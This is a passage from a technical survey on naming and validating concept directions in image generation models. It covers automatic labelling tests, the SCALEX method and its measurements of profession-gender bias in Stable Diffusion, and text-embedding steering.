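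CLIP can score images against any phrase, so the list of candidate names can be any length, but someone still has to write it. The scores also reflect associations in CLIP's training data. A vision-language model can write the phrase from pairs of images, as one did for SliderSpace's sliders. In the ELROND study, the vision-language model only rated how much the images differed.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes an inexpensive test for such phrases. Its features capture differences between two chatbot answers, but the same test could compare an original image with an edited one. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs with the strongest activations and proposes a description. GPT-5 mini then reads 100 other strongly activating pairs and, for each, picks the answer that fits the description better, or neither. The description passes if the picks match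 the signs of the activations more often than chance would explain, so a description that names the right quality but the wrong end of the direction fails.

The test corrects for the number of features by dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by that number. With 100 features and a one-sided test, a label would pass with about 67 correct picks out of 100. It can therefore pass and still be wrong a third of the time, even on pairs where the feature is strong.

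In a stricter test, a model predicts how strongly a feature activates. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted such a test from language models to SAEs trained on image embeddings. They divide images into patches and have a model caption each one. A language model uses the captions and activations for five images to guess what the feature responds to. Using only that guess and new captions, a language model predicts the activations for ten more images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

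The score was checked in a user study. The score did not correlate with the usual measures of an SAE's quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, and those measures did not correlate with one another. This resembles what Locatello and colleagues found for autoencoders, where measures computed without reference to meaning were a poor guide to whether people would find the features meaningful. The captions also limit the score, since a feature that responds to something they leave out will look meaningless.

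Few studies compare automatic labels directly with human ones. Limpijankit and colleagues had the historians write their own labels before seeing any automatic ones. They then tried four automatic methods and had GPT-5.4 judge the results against the historians' labels. In the best method, GPT-5.2 described the 20 images that activated a concept most and summarised the descriptions. This method won 92% of its comparisons with the other three, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its labels were right, and the judge was a closely related model.

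A language model asked for a pattern will usually describe one, even for a direction that has none. For one concept, the historians wrote "no discernible correlation; human figures", while the automatic label described dim interiors, tense moments, strong backlighting and loose texture. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore recommend automatic labels only for coherent concepts, so someone has to establish first that a concept is coherent.

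In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), human annotators rated 95.8% of GPT-4o's concept labels acceptable after some work on the prompts. They preferred GPT-4o's labels to manual ones for 83.2% of the concepts about meaning, but for 38.4% of those about syntax.

A label can fit the examples a rater sees and fail elsewhere. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. SAE features with labels about meaning missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, even though converting one to the other is mechanical. The labels didn't indicate any of these failures. A similar test for images would take a "smile" direction found on studio portraits and try it on drawings or faces in profile.

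Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations, using about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated images. From the activations at step 6 of 28, it answered questions about the finished image better than a vision-language model given the blurry image predicted at that step. This method doesn't need a fixed list of attributes. To name a direction, one could compare the model's answers to the same question before and after adding the direction to the activations. Yamamoto and colleagues did not try this, and the answers might be unreliable if the edited activations are unlike any from training.

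### SCALEX: starting from the words

One can also begin with a word and look for the matching vector. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, do this because the methods of Haas and colleagues and of Park and colleagues leave every direction for a person to interpret. SCALEX works as follows:

1. Give a prompt, such as "a doctor", to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an added adapter that lets it predict a finished image from noise in one pass.
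2. Record the bottleneck activation during that pass, a vector of $1280 \times 8 \times 8 = 81{,}920$ values.
3. Repeat with other prompts and compare the vectors by cosine distance.

The method needs no training and takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt. The adapter matters because ordinary bottleneck activations change from one denoising step to the next. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the vector for "a portrait of a woman" gives a direction. Adding this direction changed images of a king, a farmer and a scientist to show women.

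To measure the model's assumptions about gender, Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten neutral prompts for each of ten professions, and added a male and a female version of each. With $h_0$, $h_m$ and $h_f$ as the vectors for the three versions and $d$ as cosine distance, they computed

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0).$$

A positive value means the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. Images were then generated from the neutral prompts, and CLIP classified the people in them as men or women. The table also includes SDXL, a larger model.

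| Profession | Δ, SD 1.5 | Women, SD 1.5 | Δ, SDXL | Women, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% | 0.0172 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25% | 0.0398 | 10% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23% | 0.0472 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10% | 0.0616 | 7% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
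| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 2% | 0.0736 | 0% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

The distances track the images fairly well. The correlation between $\Delta$ and the share of women is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. But in both models, "chef" is more balanced than "doctor" by distance, even though far fewer of the chefs are women. Four of the 100 "neutral" prompts contain "his" or "her", including one about a teacher and "her students", which may have shifted the results slightly.

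CLIP agreed with manual labels on 96% of 1,800 images, so the counts are probably sound, but this validates only CLIP's choice between two words, not the vectors. Changing the wording tests the vectors better. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man", with pronouns, or with a phrase such as "who is a woman" gave similar results, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. For SDXL, the correlation was only 0.66 with the "who is" phrase and 0.50 with "Ms." and "Mr.", so wordings with the same intended meaning can give noticeably different vectors.

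Another test ranked gender-neutral descriptions of hair by their distance from "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". A bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to the man, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to the woman. ChatGPT then summarised the ranking without being told which end was closer to the man and which to the woman. As with the professions, images generated from the descriptions largely agreed with the distances.

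A direction made from words can still have the wrong name. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) have a language model write pairs of prompts, and they average the differences between the paired text embeddings to get a direction. When the pairs for "age" contrasted young women with old men, the direction also changed gender. Balancing the pairs and averaging only over words such as "young" and "old" gave a cleaner edit.

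They also automate the choice of step size. Their procedure generates images at several strengths, adjusts the strengths until neighbouring images differ by similar amounts, and discards strengths that change the original too little or too much. A person must still check what changed, because the procedure measures only the amount of change.

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) likewise found that editing with plain differences between text embeddings changed unrelated parts of the picture. They instead compare prompts with and without a word such as "laughing" in the space of a sparse autoencoder, and keep only the entries that grow most when the word is present. To combine the directions from many prompt pairs, they stack them in a matrix and take its top singular vector. This is nearly PCA, but the directions all represent the same known attribute, so the result can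 be named after it.

Starting from words gives every direction a name, but it finds only attributes that the prompts mention. The profession test measures gender because Zeng and colleagues put gender into the prompts. PCA and the Jacobian can find controls that nobody thought to look for, but those controls still have to be named afterward.

Zeng and colleagues widened the search by feeding in captions from existing datasets. They computed vectors for 24,700 captions of food photographs, grouped them with a clustering algorithm and used a language model to summarise the captions in each group. Most groups were ordinary categories such as soups, sandwiches and pies, but one contained food on square plates and another contained food on rectangular plates, so the model apparently separates dishes by plate shape as well as by food. They also mapped 500,000 captions from a general collection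 of web images.

The captions could also suggest names for unnamed directions. One could compare a principal component of the bottleneck activations with the differences between many pairs of caption vectors and use the closest matches as candidate names. Because a leading component has high variance, many unrelated differences would partly line up with it, so a match would have to be clearly closer than those of random pairs. Zeng and colleagues did not try this, and SCALEX works only on models with a U-Net.

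Captions also leave things out. Zeng and colleagues cite wine glasses that come out only half full as a pattern that is easy to miss. If no caption mentions how full a glass is, a summary of the captions won't either. PCA and the Jacobian also wouldn't reveal the pattern if the level never changed, since a constant has no variance and its derivative is zero. Someone has to ask for a full glass and look at the picture to notice it.
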